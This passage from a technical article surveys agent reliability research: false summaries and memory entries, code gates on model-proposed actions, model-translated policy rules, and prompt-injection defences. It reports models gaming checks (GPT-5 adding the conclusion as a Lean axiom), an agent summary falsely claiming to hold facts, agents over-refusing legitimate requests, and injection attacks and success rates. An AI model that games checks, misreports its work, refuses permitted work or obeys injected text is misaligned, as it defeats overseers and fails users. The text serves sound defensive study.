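A false report does more damage when the agent reads it again later. In long tasks, the history of tool calls outgrows the model's context window, so many systems have a model replace the older part with a summary. The agent then relies on the summary, where any mistake looks just like a fact from a tool.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote using the summary prompt of OpenClaw, an agent system. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers lacked a source in the tool outputs or an earlier summary, but 67.7% of the entries for unfinished work had no source. These figures are upper bounds, because the labelling model tended to miss real sources.

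Invented tasks matter because agents carry them out. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the task as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry. The tool outputs didn't support 22 of these entries and contradicted another 3.

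Min and Chen's remedy is another model that judges whether each entry has a source and deletes those that don't. Across two benchmarks and two agent models, this raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The judge can be wrong, but it can only delete entries, so it can't add a false one.

Summaries can also include false claims about their own contents. In a test described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent's summary included a claim that it had maintained all ten facts the agent was supposed to remember, but it contained none of them.

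Memory products, which store information from conversations for later use, can introduce another error by recording uncertain remarks as facts. Kwon found in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) that two such products, mem0 and LangMem, took a passing remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion and rewrote it as a flat statement that she was an administrator. An agent that controlled access then approved requests Alice wasn't entitled to make. Storing the remark word for word kept its uncertainty, and agents were usually more cautious with hedged wording.

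A false fact in memory may once have been true. When Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that never reached the memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% to 75% of her requests. The test was small, with 16 requests per product, and Kwon designed it so that the decision depended entirely on the stored fact.

Labels are a weak defence against false claims in an agent's memory. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes systems that can label carried-over statements as earlier claims, not verified facts. In Kwon's tests, an "unverified" tag reduced wrong grants but didn't stop them, and ordering agents to distrust the memory made them refuse to decide even when the memory was correct. Giving the agent an authoritative directory to check against solved the problem for all three models tested, though the directory in that experiment was always right.

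Models are also unreliable at finding bad memory entries after a failure. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in an agent's memory, which raised its failure rate by 43 percentage points. The agent quoted the distorted entry in 97% of its wrong answers. When asked to diagnose these cases without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of them.

When code can look up a fact again, the safest summary omits its value. After the failed request for ACCT-88213-K, code can store the account number, the time of the request and the error status. If the customer asks again an hour later, the agent has to call the account service because its notes contain no balance to quote.

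## Letting code rule on the actions a model proposes

Unlike misreporting a balance, cancelling the wrong booking changes the underlying record. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran gpt-4o-mini on the *τ²-Bench* airline tasks and found that 78% of its failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. A gate, which is code that decides whether to carry out an action the model proposes, can prevent some of these failures.

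### From a proposal to an action

Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, describe a complete design of this kind, which they call Governed APA. Their example is a contact-centre company that sets up accounts for new employees. For each employee, the system has to choose a level of checking: standard, enhanced, or human approval, which holds back sensitive access until a person signs off. In outline, it works like this:

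1. The builder fixes a closed list of actions, here the three levels.
2. Code checks that the employee's record has the necessary fields in the right format.
3. The model reads the record and proposes one level, with a reason and a confidence score.
4. A gate computes the policy floor, which is the least strict level the policy allows for this employee. If the model has proposed something less strict, the gate raises it to the floor.
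5. If the model's answer is unusable, for example because it names a level that isn't on the list, a fallback made of ordinary rules chooses the level instead.
6. Code logs the proposal, any change the gate made, any use of the fallback, and the final level.

The rule for the floor is short:

```
if access is high and (manager, executive or contractor):  human approval
else if access is high or contractor:                      enhanced
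else:                                                      standard
```

A supervisor who works as a contractor and has high access therefore needs human approval. If the model proposes "enhanced", the gate changes it to "human approval" and the log shows both. When the policy changes, the company replaces this function without changing the model or its prompt.

A gate can also fail, for instance if a field it needs is missing. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the action goes through, so that the crash doesn't block legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which checks tool calls against rules written in the programming language Lean, instead blocks the call if a value is missing. For cancellations and payments, blocking seems better, because an agent can retry a blocked action but often can't undo a completed one.

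### Why the result can't fall below the floor

Pacella and colleagues call their guarantee floor safety. Put the options in order from least to most strict, o₁ ≺ o₂ ≺ … ≺ oₘ. For an employee record *e*, let π(e) be the model's proposal, f(e) the policy floor and D(e) the fallback's choice. The system then executes g(e), where "max" means the stricter of two options:

```
g(e) = D(e)                if the proposal is unusable
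g(e) = max(π(e), f(e))     otherwise
```

The property is that, for every record e that passes the format check, the executed action g(e) is at least as strict as the policy floor f(e), written g(e) ⪰ f(e).

The proof has two cases. If the proposal is usable, g(e) is the stricter of two options, one of which is f(e), so it can't be less strict than f(e). If the proposal is unusable, g(e) is D(e), and the builder has ensured that D(e) ⪰ f(e) by computing both from the same rules. So when the floor is the strictest option, oₘ, the system executes oₘ whatever the model proposes.

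Nothing in the proof depends on how good the model is. It does depend on five assumptions:

- The record is true. The format check would accept a contractor whom somebody had entered as a permanent employee.
- The function f matches the company's policy.
- The options have a single order, and a stricter one always satisfies a rule that asks for a laxer one. Levels of approval work this way, but many choices don't. Giving a patient a drug and withholding it can each be the dangerous option.
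- The fallback never goes below the floor.
- The system has no other way to act, such as a second tool that opens accounts without going through the gate.

Pacella and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover corrupted or manipulated input, errors in the policy, mistakes in extracting records from documents or free text, prompt injection (text in the data that a model wrongly follows as an instruction), misuse of tools later in the process, or the correctness of the workflow as a whole.

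Much of what can go wrong falls under these exclusions. If a model extracting the records misread "contractor" as "permanent", the floor for a non-manager with high access would drop from human approval to enhanced, and the proof would still hold.

### The test on 166 new employees

Pacella and colleagues tested the design on 166 synthetic employee profiles that the company had supplied and judged realistic. The policy required human approval for 43 of the profiles. The researchers used two small models, Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters and llama3.1 with 8 billion, both far behind the best models of December 2026.

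| | Sensitive cases sent to a person | Other cases sent needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without the gate | 0 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| Qwen2.5 with the gate | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| llama3.1 without the gate | 43 of 43 | 10 of 123 |
| llama3.1 with the gate | 43 of 43 | 8 of 123 |
| Written rules, no model | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |

Without the gate, Qwen2.5 treated all 43 sensitive cases as risky but proposed "enhanced" for each, one level below the one that requires approval. It was still right about whether a case needed approval 74.1% of the time, because most cases didn't. A company that tracked only accuracy could easily have missed that the system never requested approval.

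Neither model had seen the policy, because Pacella and colleagues left it out of the prompt so that any improvement would have to come from the gate. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it looks, since a person who had never read the rule might also have settled for "enhanced".

A model that knows the rules breaks them much less often, but it still breaks them sometimes. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) put agents in situations that could lead to a violation. Without the policy, the agent made a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 made one in 13% to 15% of them, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. That violation rate may be tolerable for minor rules, but not for a rule where a single violation does serious harm.

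The gate couldn't reduce llama3.1's needless escalations, because it applies the stricter of the proposal and the floor, so a proposal already stricter than the floor passes unchanged. The fall from 10 to 8 must therefore come from variation between runs. Even with the gate, about one in six of the cases that llama3.1 sent to a person didn't need to be sent.

Fixing this would require a ceiling as well as a floor. Pacella and colleagues leave the ceiling for future work. For example, a policy might exempt employees with low access from human approval, and code could then lower a proposal that was too strict. But the closer the ceiling is to the floor, the less the model has to decide, and it has no choice left if the two are the same.

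### What the model adds when code can compute the floor

The written rules alone sent all 43 sensitive cases to a person and no others, which shows that this decision doesn't need a model. The result was guaranteed because the answer key comes from the same policy as the rules, so it isn't evidence that the policy is sensible.

Pacella and colleagues agree that a rule would suffice here. They treat the decision as a stress test because companies increasingly delegate such choices to models. They also argue that a model is still useful where the policy leaves a choice open, such as which role profile an employee should get or whether to go above the floor.

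Their figures don't establish that usefulness. In one run, the gate overruled Qwen2.5 in 143 of the 166 cases, raising 43 to human approval and 100 from standard to enhanced. The model could affect the level only in the other 23, and it sent none of those to a person. On role profiles, which had no gate, its choice matched the written rules for 49.6% of employees and stayed the same across three runs for 78.9%. The model clearly affected the results there, but we can't tell from its agreement with the rules whether it improved them.

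A builder can make the same comparison by letting the fallback decide every case, and keep the model only if it outperforms the fallback. The model may well do better when cases contain information that the rules can't process, such as a manager's note that a new employee will handle payroll. The model can then raise the level, and if it misses the note, the floor still applies.

### Violations and completed tasks

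In many systems, the gate can't simply move a proposal up a scale. If an airline agent proposes a forbidden cancellation, the gate rejects it, and the agent has to choose another action. Experiments are needed to show how this affects the task.

Nguyen's *VerAct* tested a design in which a model proposes actions and symbolic code checks them. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the design completed 80.1% of tasks without violating a constraint, while guardrails generated as code achieved only 15.4% success. The design should prevent violations if the constraints are coded correctly, so the success rate is more informative than the absence of violations. The 15.4% alone doesn't show whether the generated guardrails blocked sound actions or failed in some other way.

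Nguyen also had models verify actions, which lowered performance by 41%. The main causes were confusion about time (62.9%) and errors in arithmetic (33.5%). Code handles time and arithmetic exactly, so it is better suited to these checks than a model.

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of the checks they built for the airline agent, the car assistant and the medical assistant. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. A violation here means the agent broke at least one requirement that code could enforce.

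| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no violations occurred, because code rejected every call that failed a check. Without them, the agent committed at least one violation in 62% of the medical tasks when simulated users tried to provoke violations.

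The gains in completed tasks are less certain. The airline gains could easily be due to chance. The medical gain is statistically significant against an agent with the same eight tools, but not against one that wrote its own web requests and completed 64% of tasks. The evidence suggests that the checks did no harm, but it clearly shows a benefit only for the car assistant.

The violation rates may include harmless actions, because Hong and colleagues counted a task as a violation if the agent couldn't supply information that a check needed. The rate of zero can also make the checks look better than they are. It means only that no call failed a check and still went through, and the check on who owns a ticket relies on a customer ID that the model fills in.

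Hong and colleagues think the checks can help because a rejected call comes back with an explanation. The agent learns which requirement it broke and can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

Reddy and colleagues saw a larger gain on the airline tasks with four simple gates. With gpt-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same improvement. With gpt-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

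Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate rejected an action. On those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, the user gives the agent a false time to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it did so in at most 1 of 16. A better prompt wouldn't have helped much, because the model already had the rule but relied on the customer's claim, whereas the gate read the booking.

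*NOMOS* reports that, with gemma-4-26B, its gate reduced the share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The total number of state-changing calls also fell, from 353 to 116. A looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation lowers the 66.3% to 36.8%.

### What gates cost in usefulness

A gate that blocked every action would allow no violations. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) concede this about their own proposal for making agents safe, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Floor safety has the same limitation, since sending all 166 employees' cases to a person would satisfy it. The common objection that gates make agents less useful therefore deserves an answer.

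Some gates block calls they should allow. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's answer key. All 161 of their cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but 40 of their baggage gate's 42 rejections blocked a call that the answer key required. Agents also don't always recover from a correct rejection. In one task, gpt-4o-mini kept proposing calls that the gate rejected, and it failed all five attempts.

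A gate adds little where the tools already check the rules. On eight tasks from the benchmark's online shop, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when Reddy and colleagues added their gates. The drop could be due to chance, but they traced most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries the shop's own tools would have accepted.

Sankar and colleagues' results from November 2026 are less favourable than Hong's. They ran five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on all three parts of *τ²-Bench*. Without a gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. With a gate that told the agent only that a call had been blocked, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. When the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the result without a gate.

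The benefit in that test was also modest. The ungated agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or about 2%. Preventing such calls would be worth a possible loss of one or two points in completed tasks if they made unauthorised payments, but perhaps not if they priced a suitcase wrongly.

The same system reduced usefulness far more on DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attacks on the agent. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents no permission to change anything, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part, where tasks rarely require changes, success stayed at about 75%. The loss therefore came from a policy that forbade changes the tasks required, and a better-built gate could not have prevented it.

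Less extreme policies can also forbid useful work. In *NOMOS*, a gate for a banking agent allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill, the gate blocked the payment. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance.

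*Sapien* has a model write a policy for each task before the agent starts. These policies often prevent the agent from finishing because the model can't see the data and makes wrong assumptions about it, or because it leaves out a tool the agent needs for reading. A more detailed policy can be less restrictive in practice. If a policy can only allow or forbid all email, a cautious author tends to forbid it, whereas a rule that allows one email to Alice lets the agent continue.

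The results conflict partly because of how benchmarks score agents. *τ²-Bench* grades the final state of the database, and several of its airline tasks can lead the agent to make a forbidden change, so blocking that change can turn a failure into a success. On eight tasks chosen because they were especially likely to lead to such changes, Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30 points, compared with 12.4 points on all 50 tasks. A company whose customers mostly make routine requests should expect a smaller gain, and wrongly blocked actions will matter more.

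A log helps builders find those wrong rejections before they reach customers. *NOMOS* replayed its rules over recorded conversations and found one that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in conversations that had ended successfully. Any builder with such records can do the same before switching on a gate. Replaying rules is fast because each decision takes microseconds. In a reimplementation of a rival design that has a model approve each change, conversations took 74% longer on average.

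When code rejects a call, naming the broken rule can also help the agent correct it. In Sankar and colleagues' test, doing so raised the share of blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. The share is low partly because many blocked actions should never happen.

Code can sometimes find the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues' software found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 calls rejected for containing a wrong value, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. They tested this only on recorded conversations. In 18 cases the alternative was to charge a card instead of using a travel certificate. The policy allows that, but the customer should have a say.

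Code can also intervene while the model is still writing the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) restricts the model's output so that it can't produce a call that breaks a rule about the order of events. The system followed such rules in every test and completed at least as many tasks as other guardrail systems. That comparison doesn't show how its task completion compares with that of an agent with no guardrail.

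### What a check before the action can't settle

Some facts don't exist yet when the agent proposes an action. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with a care-home robot. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

Before the robot moves, software can check that the plan includes only permitted rooms and avoids rest periods. Only current sensor data can show that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, or that the corridor is dim and the robot should slow down. The system can detect a resident stepping into the robot's path, or limit the force of its arm as it hands over a glass, only while the robot is moving.

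Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a safe agent needs a separate check at each of these three stages. If each check works 99% of the time and nothing more is known about how their failures overlap, the strongest guarantee is that all three work at least 97% of the time (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2). This is a position paper without an experiment, and it is most convincing for robots, since an airline agent, for example, has no arm to control.

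An airline's record can change between a check and the action it allows. Code that checks a proposed cancellation may read at 9:59 that the flight hasn't left, and the cancellation may run at 10:01, after departure. If the booking and the flight status are in one database, code can do the check and the change in a single transaction, so nothing can change in between.

Sankar and colleagues tie each customer's confirmation to the exact action and the state of the record at the time, and let it be used only once. They also log an action as started before the tool runs. If the agent issues a $150 certificate and the request times out, nobody knows whether the certificate went through, and an agent that tries again may issue two. Because the first attempt is in the log, the gate can block the second until someone finds out whether the first succeeded.

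The gate also needs the log to add up what the agent has already paid. If it looked at only one call at a time, it might allow a $100 refund five times in a row, although the policy allows $100 in total.

Checking the whole plan in advance would avoid some of these problems, but many agents have no full plan to check because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no way of representing plans that allows both a complete check beforehand and open-ended planning. A fixed procedure, like the one for new employees, is easier to check because the builder has already decided the order of the steps.

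A gate on tool calls also doesn't check what the agent tells people. A medical agent that ignores an allergy when giving advice can hurt a patient without calling a tool. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks that did harm through the reply itself succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the gate on and 41.0% without it.

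## Rules that a model has translated or written

A gate enforces rules that somebody has put into code. Coding a long policy by hand is slow, so some builders leave the formalization (the translation of a natural-language rule or statement into logic or code) to a model. The checker that applies the result may be sound, meaning that it never passes anything the formal rule forbids, but this doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. If the translation has lost a condition, the checker reliably enforces the wrong rule and may log a pass for something the original rule forbids.

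### A refund rule with a condition missing

The airline's cancellation rule shows how this happens. As before, F stands for "part of the trip flown", B for "booked within 24 hours", A for "airline cancelled", C for "business class", I for "insured" and R for "reason covered". Here is a correct translation and one that has lost its first condition:

```
correct:  may_cancel = not F and (B or A or C or (I and R))
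faulty:   may_cancel = B or A or C or (I and R)
```

Suppose a business-class customer flies to Denver and then asks the airline to cancel the whole booking and refund it. F and C are both true. The correct rule forbids the cancellation, and the agent hands the case to a human. The faulty rule allows it, and the airline refunds a trip that the customer has half used. A solver (a program that works out what follows from logical formulas) could produce a valid proof that the faulty rule permits this cancellation.

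Six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations, and the two rules give different results for 29 of them. All 29 involve a partly flown trip, so tests that use only unflown bookings would not reveal the mistake.

### What stays guaranteed

If a model drafts the rules and people review them before deployment, the gate guarantees that no action that passes through it will break the approved rules, provided its input data is accurate. Whether those rules match the policy depends on the reviewers.

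A model can also write rules at run time for the task at hand, as in *Sapien*. Code still enforces them, but nobody has reviewed them, and the next run may produce different ones. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to a similar system called Conseca. Their own system, FORGE, blocks tool calls that break rules written in advance in Datalog, a logic language. They accept that FORGE therefore can't adapt its policy to new tasks.

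Finally, a model can formalize each claim separately, for instance to check a chatbot's answer against a company's policy, and a solver can then check whether the claim follows. The solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises the model wrote. Those premises may not match the text, and nobody has time to review them if the system checks every answer as it arrives.

### Proofs from invented premises

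*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested how often models exploit this gap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, were given 303 logic problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to classify as true, false or uncertain. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and then prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks the proof but accepts any axioms, so a model could cheat by listing the conclusion as an axiom.

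Kim and colleagues found little sign of cheating when a model wrote the axioms and the proof together. They found little even after telling the model which answer to prove and hinting that a literal translation might not be enough. Models that couldn't find a proof usually reported failure. A model judge classified 124 wrong answers and found the translation faithful in 95 of them.

The results changed when the researchers split the work into two steps. The model first wrote the axioms, then received them back with an instruction to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after its attempts at a proof had failed.

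DeepSeek-R1 altered its axioms only twice, but it made mistakes when first writing them. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to prove the conclusion, and then added the conclusion as an axiom, but it still answered "uncertain".

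Each of the researchers' ways of detecting bad translations misses some of them:

- Comparing the axioms before and after the proof step reveals GPT-5's additions, but not DeepSeek-R1's misreading, because those axioms never changed.
- Asking for a proof of the conclusion and, separately, of its negation reveals a problem if both succeed. It misses a misreading that supports only one answer. It also raises an alarm when the original premises contradict each other, as some did.
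- Comparing the model's answers with an answer key works in a benchmark, but a deployed system has no key. It also misses a bad translation that happens to give the right answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 classified the suspicious cases. When the researchers checked 50 of them by hand, they found six errors that it had missed, so undetected mistranslations may be more common than these results suggest.

### Translating there and back

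Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried a way to check translations of rules into logic without an answer key, using 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code (*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*). A model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it, up to three times.

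Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed without repair, depending on the model and the legal code. Repair raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%, or to 91% and 95% when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures.

Passing is only weak evidence of a good translation. A small, separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. Before any repair, it judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed and 24% of those that failed. One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed.

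The design explains much of this, because the second formula comes from the back-translation, not the original rule. For the faulty refund rule, an accurate back-translation would list the four grounds for cancelling and leave out flown trips, since the formula doesn't mention them. Translating that text into logic gives the faulty formula again, so the two formulas match and the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A model that did the last two steps perfectly would pass every formula, however bad. The check probably works as well as it does because rules that are hard to translate once are hard to translate again.

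An experiment in *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) supports this explanation. Clark and Katz planted single errors in correct formulas and ran a similar round trip with small models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. On one benchmark of simple sentences, the round trip rejected only 22% of the faulty formulas. On longer sentences, it rejected 98.8% of the faulty formulas but also 99.1% of the correct ones, so its rejections reflected the difficulty of the sentences more than errors in the formulas.

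Comparing the back-translation with the original rule is more useful. A person who knows the airline's policy can read the two side by side and notice that flown trips are missing, without reading any logic.

### Translating several times

Another option is to translate the original text repeatedly. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) have a model produce ten translations and use a solver to group the equivalent ones. If two of the ten drop a condition by chance, the solver separates them from the translations that keep it. This would also expose the inconsistency Kim and colleagues saw when a model translated the same sentence with "some" in one run and "every" in another. But if the model misreads the rule the same way every time, all ten translations will be wrong and fall into the same group.

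Hou and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, used the groups to choose training examples for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training raised the share of exactly correct first attempts from 16% to 44% on FOLIO, one of the two benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used. A rate of 44% is still far too low for a small model to formalize a policy without review.

Disagreement also helps reviewers, because a solver can produce a specific case on which two formulas differ. For the refund rule, the reviewer might be asked whether a business-class customer who has already flown the outbound flight may cancel, which is easier to answer than whether a formula is right.

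### Comparing the formula with a grammar

FOL-Proof itself keeps models out of the verdict. It works like this:

1. A large hand-built grammar of English produces the possible readings of a sentence.
2. Fixed code translates each reading into logic.
3. A solver compares these formulas with the one the model wrote.

The system accepts a formula that matches at least one reading. It rejects a formula only if it has searched all the readings it can translate and found no match. Otherwise it abstains.

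Clark and Katz tested it on about 64,600 formulas from three benchmarks, many with a planted error such as a deleted condition. It accepted every correct formula and rejected every faulty one. On the 2,000 longest and hardest formulas, the best model judge rejected only half of the faulty ones. That judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so a current frontier model might do much better.

The perfect score also depends on which sentences were in the test. When FOL-Proof was given all the correct translations from ProofWriter, one of the benchmarks, it abstained on 22% of them. The planted-error test had no abstentions, so it must have left out the sentences the system couldn't handle.

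Abstaining leaves many questions unanswered when each conclusion depends on many sentences. Clark and Katz had a program answer reasoning questions only if FOL-Proof had accepted every formula involved. All its answers were right, but it answered only 26% to 70% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

The system can also accept a reading that nobody intended. It accepted formulas meaning "no A is P" for sentences of the form "some A is not P". The grammar allows that reading, but people rarely mean it. If an airline's rule "some tickets are not refundable" were translated this way, its gate would refuse every refund.

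A model also helped write FOL-Proof's settings for each subject area, such as whether "cat" names one animal or a class of animals. Code applies these settings the same way every time, so a wrong setting would produce wrong readings throughout. Clark and Katz tested the settings partly on benchmark cases, so accuracy may be lower in a new subject area. Because FOL-Proof checks one sentence at a time, a builder also needs to confirm that every sentence of the policy has a formula.

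### A proof about constraints that a model wrote

Model-written guardrail code did badly in Nguyen's comparison with VerAct, so it matters how a builder tests such code before use. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a thorough procedure. A model writes the policy as a Python function, along with constraints that specify what must hold before and after the function runs. The function then goes through three stages before deployment:

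1. *Validation.* A model lists ambiguities in the user's request and asks about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation.
2. *Testing.* A model writes test cases and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. *Verification.* A program called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the constraints and tries again, up to a limit.

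Nagini uses no model, and its proof covers all inputs that meet the starting conditions, which no set of tests can do. But a model writes the constraints, and when it revises them, its input includes the function they should check. If the function and the constraints both fail to account for flown trips, Nagini will still prove that they agree. Miculicich and colleagues concede that the proof is only as good as the user's check that the constraints reflect what she wants.

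Errors can also enter at run time, because a model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text. Even a perfect cancellation function would approve the Denver refund if that model wrongly recorded that no flight had been taken.

VeriGuard's experiments don't establish how much formal verification adds. In a test of its stages with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks on the agent succeeded 53.5% of the time without a defence and about 10% of the time with the first draft of the policy. The rate reached zero before the formal verification stage. In the main test with the same model, an ordinary model judge also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40% of their tasks with it, compared with 63% with VeriGuard. On a separate benchmark of rules for web agents, 3% to 5% of VeriGuard's decisions were wrong.

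### Checking that every requirement has a rule

One of the two checks that Palumbo and colleagues apply when a model translates a policy for FORGE is for *coverage*. The system splits the policy into numbered requirements, and each Datalog rule has to name the requirement it implements. A simple comparison finds requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement. This would catch the missing condition on flown trips, as long as the numbered list includes that condition.

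A rule can name the right requirement and still misstate it, so the *faithfulness* check has a model describe each rule in English without seeing the original requirement, then compare the description with that requirement. The system also has a model judge whether the policy allows each action in some recorded conversations. It then revises the rules until they give the same answers as the judge or somebody finds that the judge was wrong. The same model translates the policy and judges the actions, so a misreading it makes in both roles goes unnoticed.

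The researchers produced ten translations of the airline policy this way, and all ten agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. On three new tasks, a hand-written policy led to success in all 15 trials, but only three of the ten translations matched it. Among the five translations from the final version of the procedure, 8 of 75 trials failed, and in 7 of these the gate blocked a cancellation it should have allowed. The main mistake was to require a covered reason for every cancellation, when the airline requires one only from customers who rely on their insurance. In effect, the rule had become:

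```
may_cancel = not F and R and (B or A or C or I)
```

The recorded conversations couldn't reveal this because they contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge had ruled against all three. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched those rulings. A test set for this rule needs at least one permitted cancellation on each of the four grounds, as well as cases that the rule should refuse. Someone who knows the policy should supply the right answers, because a model that misread the rule may misjudge the cases too.

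### Keeping the check out of the model's reach

Kim and colleagues found that models sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task. An agent should therefore have no way to edit the check or the data the check uses.

An instruction isn't enough to ensure this. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 not to change the axioms, but asked it to return the complete file, including the axioms. A safer program would store the axioms itself, accept only the proof from the model, and reject any proof that introduces a new axiom. FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover policies that let an agent modify them or the process that enforces them. A builder should keep the policy and the enforcing process under an account the agent can't use, and have a person approve any change that a model suggests.

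The data is harder to protect, because an agent's ordinary work changes it. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule for requests such as "delete the largest file", which allowed the deletion if a file listing showed that the agent had picked the right file. But after deleting it, the agent could request a new listing, and the rule would then allow it to delete the next-largest file too. They added a rule that blocks the deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows that a different file is the largest. The problem is more direct in Rhodes's credit agent, which itself writes the consent field that a gate would read.

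## Hostile text inside the data

People outside a system can also put text in front of its model by emailing the agent, posting a review or submitting a document. Some of that text may contain instructions to do things the user never wanted. If the model follows them, this is called prompt injection.

It can happen because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls reach the model as one long text. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing agents that keep data from one request to the next, traces the problem to this shared channel. Training makes models give some parts of the text more weight than others, but nothing in the format stops a model from acting on a sentence in a supplier's document.

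A fact layer that copies documents faithfully also copies any hostile sentences in them, so it doesn't protect the agent by itself. Code can correctly confirm that a document arrived on Tuesday, came from the supplier, and contains a request for confidential files, and the model may still send the files. To prevent that, code has to track the *provenance* of each piece of data (where it came from and what influenced it) and restrict what the agent can do once an outsider's text has influenced the agent.

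### How often injection succeeds

Many tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. The benchmark places attacks in the content that tools return. Palumbo and colleagues found that an undefended agent using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did what the attacker wanted in 25.2% of attacked runs.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. In *AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark, standard attacks succeeded at most 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks tailored to the scenario succeeded slightly more often, at 5.6% and 3.0%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reported attack success rates of 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% for GPT-5.5 on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work.

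GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable despite the 0.0%, because a benchmark repeats a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can keep changing the text until something works. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large exercise in which attackers did this and got past every frontier model tested. A low rate of successful attacks may be good enough for an agent that can only draft replies, but not for one that can move money.

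### How FORGE tracks influence

Palumbo and colleagues designed FORGE on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey hostile text. It watches the agent from outside:

1. Code records each message, tool call and tool result as an event.
2. Code links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A model's output depends on everything in the conversation that the model received.
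3. Code labels some events at their source, for example as untrusted or secret.
4. Datalog rules pass these labels along the links.
5. Before a consequential action runs, a monitor applies the rules. If they forbid the action, the monitor blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent.

In plain words, the rules for outgoing messages are:

```
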